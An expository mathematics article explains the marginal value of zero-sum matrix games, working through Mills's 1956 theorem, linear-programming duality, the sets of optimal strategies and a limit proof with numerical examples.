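# Computing the Marginal Value of a Matrix Game by Linear Programming

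## What is the marginal value of a matrix game?

The marginal value of a matrix game is the rate at which the game's value starts to change when its payoffs shift slightly in a chosen direction. The mathematician Harlan Mills introduced the idea in 1956. He proved that this rate is itself the value of a game in which the players may use only strategies that were optimal before the shift. He also proved that one can compute it by solving a single linear program, an optimisation problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the constraints on it are linear.

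### Matrix games and the minimax theorem

A matrix game is a table of numbers. One player picks a row, the other picks a column at the same time, and the column player pays the row player the entry where the two cross. If the entry is negative, the row player pays the column player instead. One player's gain is the other's loss, so game theorists call such games zero-sum. Rock-paper-scissors is an example with three rows and three columns, where the entry is 1 if the row player wins, −1 if she loses and 0 for a tie.

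In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses to an opponent who always plays paper. Dantzig (1956) credited John von Neumann with the foundations of game theory in *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem*, and repeated one of its early lessons, that in most games a player does better to mix her choices than to stick to one. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the rows, usually written x, or over the columns, usually written y. If M is the table of payments and the players draw independently, the expected payment is xᵀMy, the sum of all the entries, each weighted by the probability that play lands on it.

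Suppose the column player knows x, but not which row will come up. A cautious row player then judges x by the smallest entry of Mᵀx, her expected payoff against the column that is worst for her. She can ignore mixtures of columns, because a mixture gives her a weighted average of the single-column payoffs, which is never below the smallest of them. The most she can guarantee is the maximum of this smallest entry over all x. By the same reasoning, the lowest payoff the column player can hold her to is the minimum, over all y, of the largest entry of My.

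The row player's guarantee cannot exceed the column player's ceiling. If she can be sure of 5, for example, he cannot hold her to 4. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two numbers are always equal, a result known as the minimax theorem. Their common value is the value of the game, val(M). A strategy that secures it is optimal, and O₁(M) and O₂(M) are the sets of optimal strategies for the row player and the column player. Either set may contain one strategy or infinitely many.

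The whole condition fits on one line, and Vaserstein (2006), in *Matrix Games, Linear Programming, and Linear Approximation*, uses that line as the definition of solving a game: find mixed strategies x and y and a number v such that

Mᵀx ≥ v ≥ My,

where the inequalities hold for every entry of the two vectors. Such a triple is its own proof. The left half shows that the row player can get at least v, the right half that she can get no more, and anyone can check both with a little arithmetic.

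Here is a small game to try it on.

| M | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 2 |

The game's value is 1. The row player gets 1 from row 1 whatever the column player does, and the column player can hold her to at most 1 by playing column 1. Rows 1 and 2 are identical, so any mixture of them is also optimal for the row player. The column player can also put up to half his weight on column 2, since row 3 then earns at most 2 × ½ = 1 against him. Row 3 is never part of an optimal strategy for the row player, because any weight she puts on it lowers her payoff against column 1 by that amount.

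### The value as a linear program

"Maximise the smallest entry of Mᵀx" does not look like a linear problem, because a minimum is not a linear function. The standard remedy is one extra variable, z, for the amount that the row player guarantees. Her problem then becomes a linear program (LP for short):

maximise z subject to (Mᵀx)ⱼ ≥ z for every column j, x₁ + … + xₘ = 1, x ≥ 0.

Only the column constraints bound z from above, so at the optimum z equals the smallest column payoff. For the game in the table, these constraints are x₁ + x₂ ≥ z and x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ z. Since the probabilities sum to 1, z ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and x = (1, 0, 0) attains z = 1.

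The column player has an LP of his own, with a variable w for the most he may have to pay:

minimise w subject to (My)ᵢ ≤ w for every row i, y₁ + … + yₙ = 1, y ≥ 0.

We can derive the column player's LP from the row player's alone by looking for upper bounds on z. We choose weights yⱼ ≥ 0 that sum to 1, multiply each column constraint by its weight, and add them up to get z ≤ xᵀMy. Since xᵀMy is an average of the entries of My with weights x, it is at most the largest of them. So for every choice of y, the largest entry of My is an upper bound on z, and finding the lowest such bound is exactly the column player's LP.

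Every LP has a partner of this kind, its dual. If the original is to maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, the dual is to minimise bᵀy subject to Aᵀy ≥ c and y ≥ 0. (Here x and y are any vectors that meet the constraints, and their entries need not sum to 1.) Von Stengel (2023), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, proves the easy half, weak duality, with one chain of inequalities:

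cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb.

So the objective value of an admissible x never exceeds that of an admissible y. By the duality theorem, which is harder to prove, if both LPs have admissible solutions, then both have optimal solutions and the two optimal values are equal. The theorem also covers LPs that contain equations. An equation in one LP corresponds to a variable of unrestricted sign in the other, which is why the row player's equation x₁ + … + xₘ = 1 corresponds to the column player's variable w.

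The minimax theorem follows from LP duality. Both game LPs are feasible, since any mixed strategy satisfies the constraints if z is low enough or w is high enough. Their optimal values are therefore equal, so the largest expected payoff the row player can guarantee equals the smallest upper bound the column player can enforce on it.

The connection between games and linear programming dates from the beginning of linear programming. Von Stengel recounts that when Dantzig explained his new ideas to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that duality and the minimax theorem were equivalent. Deriving duality from the minimax theorem turned out to be the harder direction. Dantzig's 1951 proof needs an extra assumption about the solution of the game, as he acknowledged. Von Stengel shows that this assumption is so strong that it makes the derivation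 nearly pointless, then gives a proof that avoids it. The marginal value requires only the easier direction, from duality to games.

### What a small change is worth

Adding 5 to every entry of a table raises the value by 5, because the row player collects 5 more however the two play. Doubling every entry doubles the value. Most changes are less uniform, and their effects are harder to predict. If the payoff in one cell goes up, the column player may avoid that column, and the row player may then move to a row that does well against the columns the column player prefers. The net effect on the value could be large, small or zero.

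To pose the question precisely, take a second table N of the same size as M. It is the direction of the change, and its entries give the speed at which each payoff moves. For a small number ε ≥ 0 the changed game is M + εN. The marginal value of M in direction N is the limit of

(val(M + εN) − val(M)) / ε

as ε falls to 0. If the limit is 3, a small step ε raises the value by about 3ε. Hartung, in *On the Marginal Value of an Antagonistic Game*, uses the same definition, also with the limit from the right, for a much wider class of games whose strategy sets need not be probability distributions.

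The quotient (val(M + εN) − val(M))/ε always lies between the smallest and largest entries of N. If the row player keeps a strategy that was optimal in M, she gets at least val(M) plus ε times the smallest entry of N, whichever column is played. If the column player keeps a strategy that was optimal in M, she gets at most val(M) plus ε times the largest entry of N. Proving that the quotient converges as ε shrinks to 0, and finding its limit, takes more work.

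The marginal value is useful when someone has a payoff table that may be inaccurate or that they could change. In *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games*, Xiang, Wang and Cai (2026) consider two competing hotels that set their room rates every night. Neither hotel knows the payoff table. Each sees only a noisy result of the two prices chosen, and an algorithm estimates the table from these results during play. The aim is to learn good strategies and estimate the value, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of rounds. If the true table is M and the estimate is M + εN, the resulting error in the value is, to first order, ε times the marginal value in direction N.

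Each payoff in the hotel model is also a linear function of the size of the party, the length of stay, and how far ahead the customer books. Increasing the lead time by a small amount ε therefore changes the payoff matrix from M to M + εN, where N holds the coefficients on lead time. The marginal value in that direction is the rate at which the game's value to the player who receives the payments changes as lead time increases.

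The same problem arises in security games. In *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (2025), each payoff is the logarithm of the probability that the sensors miss an attack, plus terms that the defender knows. The defender may not know the detection probabilities accurately. With natural logarithms, a 1% error in one miss probability changes the corresponding payoff by about 0.01, whatever the size of the probability. The value of the game then changes by about 0.01 times the marginal value in the direction that has a 1 in that cell and 0 everywhere else. A defender with money for one better sensor could compare these effects cell by cell.

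### The rate in a small example

Suppose the game M with rows (1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 2) changes to M + εN, where the direction N has rows (6, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). The row player then earns an extra 6ε when the players choose row 1 and column 1, and an extra 2ε when they choose row 2 and column 2.

| M + εN | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 + 6ε | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 + 2ε |
| Row 3 | 0 | 2 |

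Row 1 has become attractive, and the column player's natural reply is to lean towards column 2. But row 3 pays 2 in column 2, so he cannot lean too far. The best he can do is to make rows 1 and 3 equally good for her. If he plays column 1 with probability q, row 1 pays 1 + 6εq and row 3 pays 2 − 2q, and these are equal when q = 1/(2 + 6ε). Both rows then pay

(1 + 6ε)/(1 + 3ε).

The row player can guarantee the same amount by playing row 1 with probability 1/(1 + 3ε) and row 3 with probability 3ε/(1 + 3ε). Her expected payoff is then (1 + 6ε)/(1 + 3ε) against both column 1 and column 2.

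One check remains, since row 2 might beat rows 1 and 3 against the column player's mixture. It pays (1 + 4ε + 6ε²)/(1 + 3ε), and this is no more than the others pay as long as 6ε² ≤ 2ε, that is, for ε up to 1/3. So for 0 ≤ ε ≤ 1/3,

val(M + εN) = (1 + 6ε)/(1 + 3ε).

Subtracting val(M) = 1 and dividing by ε gives 3/(1 + 3ε). This tends to 3 as ε falls to 0, so the marginal value is 3.

| ε | Exact value of M + εN | 1 + 3ε |
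|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2308 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.0291 | 1.03 |

The straight line overshoots by 9ε²/(1 + 3ε). Reducing ε by a factor of ten reduces the error by a factor of about eighty.

No optimal strategy of M uses row 3, and the change doesn't affect that row's payoffs. Yet for every ε between 0 and 1/3, the row player must use row 3 with probability roughly 3ε to play optimally. If she used only rows 1 and 2, the column player could limit her expected payoff to 1 + 3ε/2 by playing column 1 with probability 1/4.

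Past ε = 1/3, row 3 drops out again and the value is 1 + 3ε/2. The new slope, 1.5, is the value of N on its own, because M hardly matters when the change is large. The marginal value of 3 describes the curve only near ε = 0.

### Why the derivative has one side

Now reverse the change, so that the bonuses become penalties. The game M − εN has rows (1 − 6ε, 1), (1, 1 − 2ε) and (0, 2). The row player abandons row 1, whose penalty is heavy and falls in the column that the column player favours. She mixes row 2, with probability 1/(1 + ε), and row 3, with probability ε/(1 + ε), and either column pays her 1/(1 + ε). The column player holds her to that amount by playing column 1 with probability (1 + 2ε)/(2 + 2ε), which makes rows 2 and 3 equally good and row 1 worse. So

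val(M − εN) = 1/(1 + ε),

and the value falls at rate 1. In direction −N the marginal value is −1.

The graph of the value along the line through M has slope 1 to the left of ε = 0 and slope 3 to the right, with a kink at 0. If the value were a smooth function of the payoffs, reversing the direction would only change the sign, and the answer would have been −3 rather than −1. The kink arises because rows 1 and 2 are interchangeable in M. Moving along the line in one direction makes row 1 better, moving in the other makes row 2 better, and the row player uses whichever is better. The same thing happens in a game with one column and two rows whose payoffs are ε and −ε. The row player picks the larger, so the value is |ε|, which has a corner at 0.

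An ordinary two-sided derivative does not exist at such a point, so the definition lets ε approach 0 only from above. This loses no information, because the direction −N covers negative ε. Chatterjee, Oliu-Barton and Saona (2024) note in *Value-Positivity for Matrix Games* that the value, as a function of the whole table, is not differentiable in the usual (Fréchet) sense, so no single linear function of N gives the first-order change in every direction, and that researchers usually study directional derivatives instead.

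A common way to estimate a slope on a computer can mislead here. It evaluates the function a small step to each side and divides the difference by the distance between the two points. In the example, steps of 0.01 give (1.0291 − 0.9901)/0.02, or about 1.95. Smaller steps bring the estimate closer to 2, but the slope isn't 2 on either side.

### Mills's paper of 1956

Before Mills, Gross (1954) proved in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The derivatives of the value of a game*, that when a single payoff varies, the value has a right-hand and a left-hand derivative, both of which can be expressed in terms of the optimal strategies.

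Mills asked how fast the value begins to change when the table moves from M in the direction of an arbitrary table N. His paper, "Marginal Values of Matrix Games and Linear Programs", appeared in *Linear inequalities and related systems*, a Princeton volume edited by Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker. Theodore Motzkin, who reviewed the volume in 1957, gave the paper one sentence and called its theorem elegant. Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona (2024), in *Marginal Values of a Stochastic Game*, credit Mills's paper with introducing the concept of marginal value.

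Chatterjee and colleagues restate both parts of the theorem. In the first part, the marginal value is the maximum over x in O₁(M) of the minimum over y in O₂(M) of xᵀNy, which is the value of the game N when both players must choose among their optimal strategies for M. The second part gives an explicit LP, about twice the size of the game, whose optimum is the marginal value.

The formula requires all the optimal strategies of both players, but solving the ordinary LP for val(M) usually yields only one for each. In the example, the LP might yield row 1 and column 1, where the entry of N is 6, or row 2 and column 1, where the entry is 0. Neither entry equals the marginal value, which is 3.

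## How can all optimal strategies of both players be described by linear constraints?

Once the value v is known, a short list of linear constraints picks out every optimal strategy of each player. The row player's optimal strategies O₁(M) are the vectors x with

x ≥ 0, x₁ + … + xₘ = 1, (Mᵀx)ⱼ ≥ v for every column j,

and the column player's optimal strategies O₂(M) are the vectors y with

y ≥ 0, y₁ + … + yₙ = 1, (My)ᵢ ≤ v for every row i.

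If x is optimal, its smallest column payoff is v, so its payoff is at least v in every column. Conversely, a mixed strategy whose payoff is at least v in every column guarantees v, and it is optimal because no strategy guarantees more. The same argument works for y with the inequalities reversed.

Each inequality keeps the points on one side of a flat boundary. The set of points that satisfy finitely many such inequalities is convex, so any mixture of two optimal strategies is also optimal. The set is also bounded, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A bounded set of this kind is a polytope, which generalizes the polygon to any number of dimensions. The minimax theorem guarantees that each player has an optimal strategy, so neither player's polytope is empty.

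In the running example, with rows (1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 2) and value 1, only two of these constraints matter. Column 1 gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, so O₁(M) is the line segment of strategies (p, 1 − p, 0) with 0 ≤ p ≤ 1. Row 3 gives 2y₂ ≤ 1, so O₂(M) is the line segment of strategies (1 − q, q) with 0 ≤ q ≤ ½.

### Leaving the value unknown

Each list needs the exact value: with 0.99 in place of 1, the row player's list would admit (0.99, 0, 0.01), which is not optimal. The two lists together, however, determine the value. With an unknown number t in place of v, they combine into the condition that Vaserstein uses to define a solved game:

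Mᵀx ≥ t ≥ My.

The left half implies that the value v is at least t, and the right half implies that it is at most t, so t = v and both x and y are optimal. Conversely, any optimal strategies x ∈ O₁(M) and y ∈ O₂(M) together satisfy both halves with t = v.

The combined inequalities also restrict which actions the players can use in optimal strategies. For any optimal x and y, the expected payoff xᵀMy is v. This payoff is an average of the entries of My weighted by x, and no entry exceeds v, so every row with positive weight must have a payoff of exactly v against y. If a row's payoff is less than v against even one optimal y, no optimal x uses that row.

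The converse is that if a column yields exactly v against every optimal x, then some optimal y uses it. Raghavan proves this harder direction in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* as the equalizer theorem. In *On Determining the Full Set of Solutions of a Finite Game*, Shapley (1951) called an action essential if some optimal strategy uses it, and inadmissible if it does worse than the value against some optimal strategy of the opponent. Every action is one or the other. In the example, rows 1 and 2 and both columns are essential, and row 3 is inadmissible.

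### Corners and square submatrices

A corner of a polytope is a point that does not lie between two other points in the polytope, and every point in the polytope is a weighted average of its corners. In the example, O₁(M) has the corners (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and O₂(M) has the corners (1, 0) and (½, ½).

Lloyd Shapley and R. N. Snow showed in 1950 that every pair of corners, one from each player's polytope, comes from a square submatrix B of M, the table that remains after deleting some rows and columns. Their formulas use cofactors. The cofactor of a cell is the determinant of what is left after deleting the cell's row and column, with a minus sign if the row number and column number add up to an odd number. (In a 1 × 1 table the cofactor is 1.) The value is

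v = det B / (the sum of all the cofactors of B).

The weight on each row of B is the sum of the cofactors in that row, divided by the same total. The weights on the columns come from the column sums in the same way, and everything outside B gets weight 0. If B has rows (a, b) and (c, d), this gives

v = (ad − bc)/S, x = (d − c, a − b)/S, y = (d − b, a − c)/S, where S = a + d − b − c.

For the game with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), the determinant is 6 and S is 4, so the value is 6/4 = 1.5. The row player's optimal strategy is x = (½, ½), and the column player's is y = (¼, ¾). Both columns give an expected payoff of 1.5 against x, and both rows give 1.5 against y.

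Raghavan proves the formula for v ≠ 0. Let x and y be corners. A column is tight if its payoff against x is exactly v, and a row is tight if its payoff against y is exactly v. Every row that x uses and every column that y uses is tight. Suppose that the rows x uses are linearly dependent when restricted to the tight columns. Then some nonzero vector u, with entries only on those rows, has payoff 0 in every tight column. Averaging over the columns with weights y gives 0 = uᵀMy = v(u₁ + … + uₘ), so the entries of u sum to 0 because v ≠ 0. For a small enough δ > 0, x + δu and x − δu are therefore both optimal, because the payoff is still v in the tight columns and still more than v in the others. But x lies halfway between them, so it cannot be a corner.

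The rows that x uses must therefore be independent, and so must the columns that y uses. By linear algebra, some of the tight rows and columns then form an invertible square submatrix B that includes every row x uses and every column y uses. With x and y restricted to B, every entry of xᵀB and By equals v. Hence y is v times the row sums of B⁻¹, and since the entries of y add up to 1, v is 1 divided by the sum of all the entries of B⁻¹. The entries of B⁻¹ are the cofactors of B, transposed and divided by det B, which gives the formula.

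*Patience of Matrix Games* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2018) gives a version that also covers v = 0. In rock-paper-scissors, the determinant is 0 and all nine cofactors are 1, so the value is 0/9 = 0 and each action has weight 3/9 = 1/3.

The theorem doesn't say that every square submatrix gives optimal strategies. The strategies still have to satisfy the constraints from the rows and columns outside B. The running example has nine square submatrices:

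| Rows of B | Columns of B | det B / cofactor sum | x and y | Optimal in M? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/1 | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0) | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1/1 | (0, 1, 0), (1, 0) | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 1/1 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1) | No, row 3 pays 2 against y |
| 2 | 2 | 1/1 | (0, 1, 0), (0, 1) | No, row 3 pays 2 against y |
| 3 | 1 | 0/1 | (0, 0, 1), (1, 0) | No, row 1 pays 1 against y |
| 3 | 2 | 2/1 | (0, 0, 1), (0, 1) | No, column 1 pays 0 against x |
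| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0/0 | None | No |
| 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 2/2 | (1, 0, 0), (½, ½) | Yes |
| 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2/2 | (0, 1, 0), (½, ½) | Yes |

The four submatrices that pass correspond to the four pairs of corners. Two of those that fail have the correct ratio, 1, but give the wrong strategy for the column player. Row 3 has weight 0 but belongs to two of the successful submatrices, because its constraint, 2y₂ ≤ 1, creates the corner (½, ½).

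### Few constraints, many corners

An m × n table has C(m + n, m) − 1 square submatrices, where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of m + n. That is 9 for the example, 184,755 for a 10 × 10 game and about 10²⁹ for a 50 × 50 game. Most of them don't give corners, but the number of corners can still be enormous.

Suppose the column player hides a coin in one of k boxes. The row player opens one box, with her left or her right hand, and wins 1 if the coin is there. She has 2k actions and he has k. The value is 1/k, and she plays optimally whenever she opens each box with total probability 1/k, however she splits it between her hands. Each corner of O₁(M) uses one hand for each box, so there are 2ᵏ corners. With 50 boxes there are about 10¹⁵, and a computer listing a million a second would need about 36 years to list them all.

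The constraints for the same polytope fit on a page or two. If we write the equation as two inequalities, each player's list has m + n + 2 inequalities, or 152 for 50 boxes. A strategy is optimal exactly when it satisfies all of them. To find the optimal strategy that is best by some linear measure, such as the one that uses the right hand most often, we give the inequalities to an LP solver, which doesn't need to list the corners. Finding a single corner is also fast. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a polynomial-time algorithm finds one suitable submatrix, although there are exponentially many candidates.

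The difference matters because the formula for the marginal value involves all optimal strategies of both players. With 50 boxes, treating each corner as an action in a new matrix game with payoffs from N would give a game with 2⁵⁰ rows.

Merging the two hands would remove the problem in the coin game, but duplicate actions are not the only source of extra corners. Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949), in *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*, showed how to construct a game whose optimal sets are two chosen polytopes, as long as their dimensions satisfy one equation and the game has enough spare actions to supply the sides. An optimal set can therefore be a cube, which in d dimensions has only 2d sides but 2ᵈ corners.

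A corner is easy to miss even in a small game. Shapley called it "tedious and profitless" to look for all the corner pairs by inverting submatrices, and devised a test for whether a list of corners is complete. He tried it on the 4 × 4 game with rows (3, 0, 6, 0), (0, 3, −3, 3), (2, 1, 3, 3) and (1, 2, 0, 1), whose value is 3/2. At one stage he had three corners for the row player, (½, ½, 0, 0), (0, 0, ½, ½) and (0, ¼, ¾, 0), which form a triangle. Each side of a polytope must have a constraint that holds with equality along that side but not throughout the polytope. The side between the first two corners had no such constraint, so the polytope had to extend beyond it. The missing corner was (1/10, 0, 3/10, 6/10).

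### When there is only one optimal strategy

If each player has only one optimal strategy, Mills's formula needs no maximum or minimum. The marginal value is simply xᵀNy.

Shapley's dimension formulas show when this happens. Let r be the rank of the table formed by the essential rows and columns, that is, its number of linearly independent rows. If v ≠ 0, the dimension of O₁(M) is the number of essential rows minus r, and the dimension of O₂(M) is the number of essential columns minus r. In the running example, the essential table is a 2 × 2 block of ones with rank 1, so both sets have dimension 2 − 1 = 1 and are line segments. In the coin game with 50 boxes, the rank is 50. The row player's polytope has dimension 100 − 50 = 50. The column player's has dimension 50 − 50 = 0, so the column player's only optimal strategy is to use every box equally often.

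Each player has only one optimal strategy when the essential table is square and invertible. For instance, Hansen and colleagues note that if M itself is square and invertible, and the determinant formulas give strictly positive weights to every row and column, then the resulting strategies are the only optimal ones. This is the case for the game with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2).

One more LP can test whether player 1 has a unique optimal strategy in a particular game. Given a corner x of O₁(M), the LP maximises, over all strategies in O₁(M), the total weight on the rows that x does not use plus the total payoff above v in the columns where x earns exactly v. If the maximum is 0, every optimal strategy satisfies the same equations as x. Because x is a corner, those equations have only one solution, so x is the only optimal strategy. Otherwise, the maximiser is a second optimal strategy. In the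 running example, starting from x = (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 1, 0). *Playing Coopetitive Polymatrix Games with Small Manipulation Cost* (2021) cites a method by Appa that tests whether any LP has a unique solution, also by solving one additional LP.

Shapley and colleagues proved that a game with unique optimal strategies still has unique optimal strategies after every small enough change of the payoffs, and that any other game can be given unique optimal strategies by an arbitrarily small change. Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, considered square tables, 2 × 2 or larger, whose entries are independent draws from one distribution. Both players then have unique optimal strategies with probability 1 if and only if no single number has a positive chance of being drawn. A second optimal strategy requires some mixture of k columns to give the same payoff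 in k + 1 rows, or the same with rows and columns swapped. This forces a certain determinant to be exactly 0, which has probability 0 when the payoffs come from a continuous distribution.

Such coincidences do happen with discrete payoffs. If a fair coin toss sets each entry of a 2 × 2 table to 1 or −1, then 14 of the 16 possible tables, all except the two versions of matching pennies, give at least one player several optimal strategies. But Zhou proved that for any fixed symmetric distribution of the entries with finite, positive variance, the chance of several optimal strategies falls exponentially as the table grows.

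Most games people write down have payoffs that come from rules, which produce repeated numbers and interchangeable actions. Ties among optimal strategies are therefore common, and they may not be visible in the payoff table. In one of Zhou's examples the rows are (0, t, −1, 2), (−t, 0, 2, −1), (1, −2, 0, 0) and (−2, 1, 0, 0). For every t > 0, both players have the same unique optimal strategy, (2, 1, t, 0)/(3 + t). At t = 0 the rows are all distinct, as are the columns, yet every (s, 1 − s, 0, 0) with s between ⅓ and ⅔ is optimal. As t falls to 0, the unique strategy approaches (⅔, ⅓, 0, 0), one end of that segment, but an LP solver given the game with t = 0 could return either end.

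## Why does the rate of change equal the value of a game restricted to optimal strategies?

Mills's formula for the marginal value of M in direction N is

max over x in O₁(M) of min over y in O₂(M) of xᵀNy.

The rate of change is the value of the restricted game, in which N sets the payoffs and both players may use only strategies that are optimal in M. If the players have several optimal strategies in M, they choose among them to do as well as possible against each other under N.

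When ε is tiny, a difference between two payoffs in M outweighs any difference in εN, so a player who moves far from her optimal strategies in M loses more through M than she can gain through N. She may still need to move a short distance from them. In the running example, the row player has to put weight of about 3ε on row 3, which no optimal strategy of M uses. The proof handles such small moves by taking limits.

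### The limit proof

Rosenberg and Sorin give the argument below for a much larger class of games in *An Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Repeated Games*. Let v = val(M), v(ε) = val(M + εN) and D(ε) = (v(ε) − v)/ε. The marginal value is the limit of D(ε), and the proof must also show that this limit exists.

Let x(ε) be an optimal strategy of the row player in the changed game M + εN, and let y be any strategy in O₂(M). In the changed game, x(ε) guarantees her at least v(ε), whatever the column player does. In M, y holds her to at most v, whatever she does. So

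v(ε) ≤ x(ε)ᵀ(M + εN)y = x(ε)ᵀMy + ε x(ε)ᵀNy ≤ v + ε x(ε)ᵀNy.

Subtracting v and dividing by ε gives

D(ε) ≤ x(ε)ᵀNy for every y in O₂(M).

This would be half of the formula if x(ε) belonged to O₁(M), but it usually doesn't. Its limits do, though. Let D⁺ be the largest number that D(ε) approaches along some sequence of ε falling to 0, and follow such a sequence. The mixed strategies form a closed and bounded set, so the strategies x(ε) have a subsequence that converges to some mixed strategy x̄. For every column j,

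(Mᵀx(ε))ⱼ + ε(Nᵀx(ε))ⱼ ≥ v(ε).

As ε falls to 0, the second term vanishes. The right-hand side tends to v, because D(ε) always lies between the smallest and the largest entry of N. What remains is (Mᵀx̄)ⱼ ≥ v for every column, so x̄ is in O₁(M). Taking the same limit in D(ε) ≤ x(ε)ᵀNy gives D⁺ ≤ x̄ᵀNy for every y in O₂(M), and hence

D⁺ ≤ max over x in O₁(M) of min over y in O₂(M) of xᵀNy.

The lower bound is the mirror image. Let y(ε) be optimal for the column player in the changed game and let x be any strategy in O₁(M). Then v(ε) ≥ xᵀ(M + εN)y(ε) ≥ v + ε xᵀNy(ε). Every limit point ȳ of the strategies y(ε) lies in O₂(M), so D⁻, the smallest number that D(ε) approaches along some sequence, satisfies

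D⁻ ≥ min over y in O₂(M) of max over x in O₁(M) of xᵀNy.

So the min-max is at most D⁻, which is at most D⁺, which is at most the max-min. In any game, the max-min is at most the min-max, so all four numbers are equal. The quotient therefore converges to the value of the restricted game.

To show that the restricted game has a value, Attia and colleagues cite Maurice Sion's theorem, which extends the minimax theorem to payoffs like xᵀNy on any two compact convex sets. The chain of inequalities also proves that the value exists, so Sion's theorem is convenient but not necessary. The proof does require von Neumann's theorem for M and for M + εN, which supplies optimal strategies for both players.

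The proof does not tell anyone how to calculate the number. A second proof does, by means of a linear program and its dual.

### The formula on the running example

In the running example M has rows (1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 2), and N has rows (6, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0). Each optimal set is a line segment with two corners, and xᵀNy takes these values at the corners:

| xᵀNy | y = (1, 0) | y = (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
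| x = (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 |
| x = (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The 3 is the smallest entry in its row and the largest in its column, so neither player gains by moving away from it. Strategies between the corners only average these entries, so they don't help either player. The restricted game is therefore worth 3, which equals the slope at ε = 0 found earlier from the exact value (1 + 6ε)/(1 + 3ε).

Direction −N negates all four entries, giving −6 and −3 in the first row and 0 and −1 in the second. Now −1 is the smallest entry in its row and the largest in its column, so the row player switches from row 1 to row 2. The two slopes at the kink, 3 and 1, come from the two ends of her segment of optimal strategies.

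The restricted game also shows which optimal strategies the players approach. As ε falls to 0, the row player's exact optimal strategy tends to (1, 0, 0) and the column player's to (½, ½), which are the solutions of the restricted game. Hartung proved that, in general, every limit point of the changed games' optimal strategies is optimal in the restricted game. In the proof above, x̄ attains the maximum once D⁺ is shown to equal it.

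This explains why, in Zhou's 4 × 4 example, the unique optimal strategy for t > 0 approaches one end, s = ⅔, of the segment of strategies (s, 1 − s, 0, 0) that are optimal at t = 0. The direction N has a 1 in row 1, column 2, a −1 in row 2, column 1, and zeros elsewhere. If the row player uses s and the column player uses r, then xᵀNy = s(1 − r) − (1 − s)r = s − r. The row player maximizes this and the column player minimizes it, so both choose the largest value available, ⅔. The restricted game therefore has value 0, which matches the rate of change, since Zhou's game has value 0 for every t. For negative t the payoff is r − s, so both players choose the other end, ⅓.

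### Tempting substitutes

Solving N with no restriction on the players gives 1.5 in the example, half the true rate. The column player's optimal strategy in N is (¼, ¾), but in M that strategy would let the row player get 1.5 instead of 1 by playing row 3. For a small ε, the column player would lose ½ in M to gain a few multiples of ε from N.

Restricting only one player is no better. If the column player must stay in O₂(M) while the row player may use any row, the answer in direction N is still 3. In direction −N, the row player would pick row 3, which carries no penalty, and the answer would be 0 instead of −1.

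It is a mistake to let the row player keep the same strategy as ε changes. Suppose she plays only row 1 in M + εN, because x = (1, 0, 0) solves the restricted game. The column player answers with column 2, and the row player gets exactly 1. Her guarantee hasn't risen, so its rate of change is 0, not 3.

Mills's formula survives this because it gives the rate at which the *value* rises, and the value allows her to choose a new strategy for each ε. In the restricted game the column player may put at most half his weight on column 2. In the changed game no rule stops him from playing column 2 all the time, and the row player has to make it unprofitable. Row 3 does that, since it pays 2 in column 2 and 0 in column 1. Moving a weight of 3ε from row 1 to row 3 lowers her payoff in column 1 from 1 + 6ε to about 1 + 3ε and raises it in column 2 from 1 to 1 + 3ε. With ε = 0.01 the figures are:

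| Row player's strategy | Column 1 pays | Column 2 pays | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.0600 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| (¼, ¾, 0) | 1.0150 | 1.0150 | 1.0150 |
| (0.97, 0, 0.03) | 1.0282 | 1.0300 | 1.0282 |

The strategy in the middle row, with a rate of 1.5, is the best the row player can do if she must choose one strategy for all small ε. A fixed strategy x from O₁(M) can never beat the marginal value. Its guarantee grows at the rate of the smallest entry of Nᵀx among the tight columns, those whose payoff against x in M is exactly v. Every column that an optimal y uses is tight, but a mixture of tight columns need not be optimal. The column player can therefore have replies to x outside O₂(M), and the minimum over this larger set is the same or lower.

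The column player's case is simpler. If he keeps playing (½, ½), his losses against rows 1, 2 and 3 are 1 + 3ε, 1 + ε and 1, so the most he can lose grows at rate 3 as ε increases.

### Unique optimal strategies and the loss of linearity

When the row player has a unique optimal strategy x in M and the column player has a unique optimal strategy y, the marginal value xᵀNy is linear in N. The rate in the direction N₁ + N₂ is therefore the sum of the rates in the directions N₁ and N₂, and reversing a direction flips the sign of the rate. Raising the payoff in row i and column j raises the value at the rate xᵢyⱼ, the probability that the players choose that row and column.

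The game with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) has the unique optimal strategies x = (½, ½) and y = (¼, ¾), so the rates for its four cells are:

| Rate of the value | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Row 2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If the 3 becomes 3 + ε, the exact value is (6 + 2ε)/(4 + ε). At ε = 0.1 that is 1.5122, and the linear estimate is 1.5 + 0.1/8 = 1.5125.

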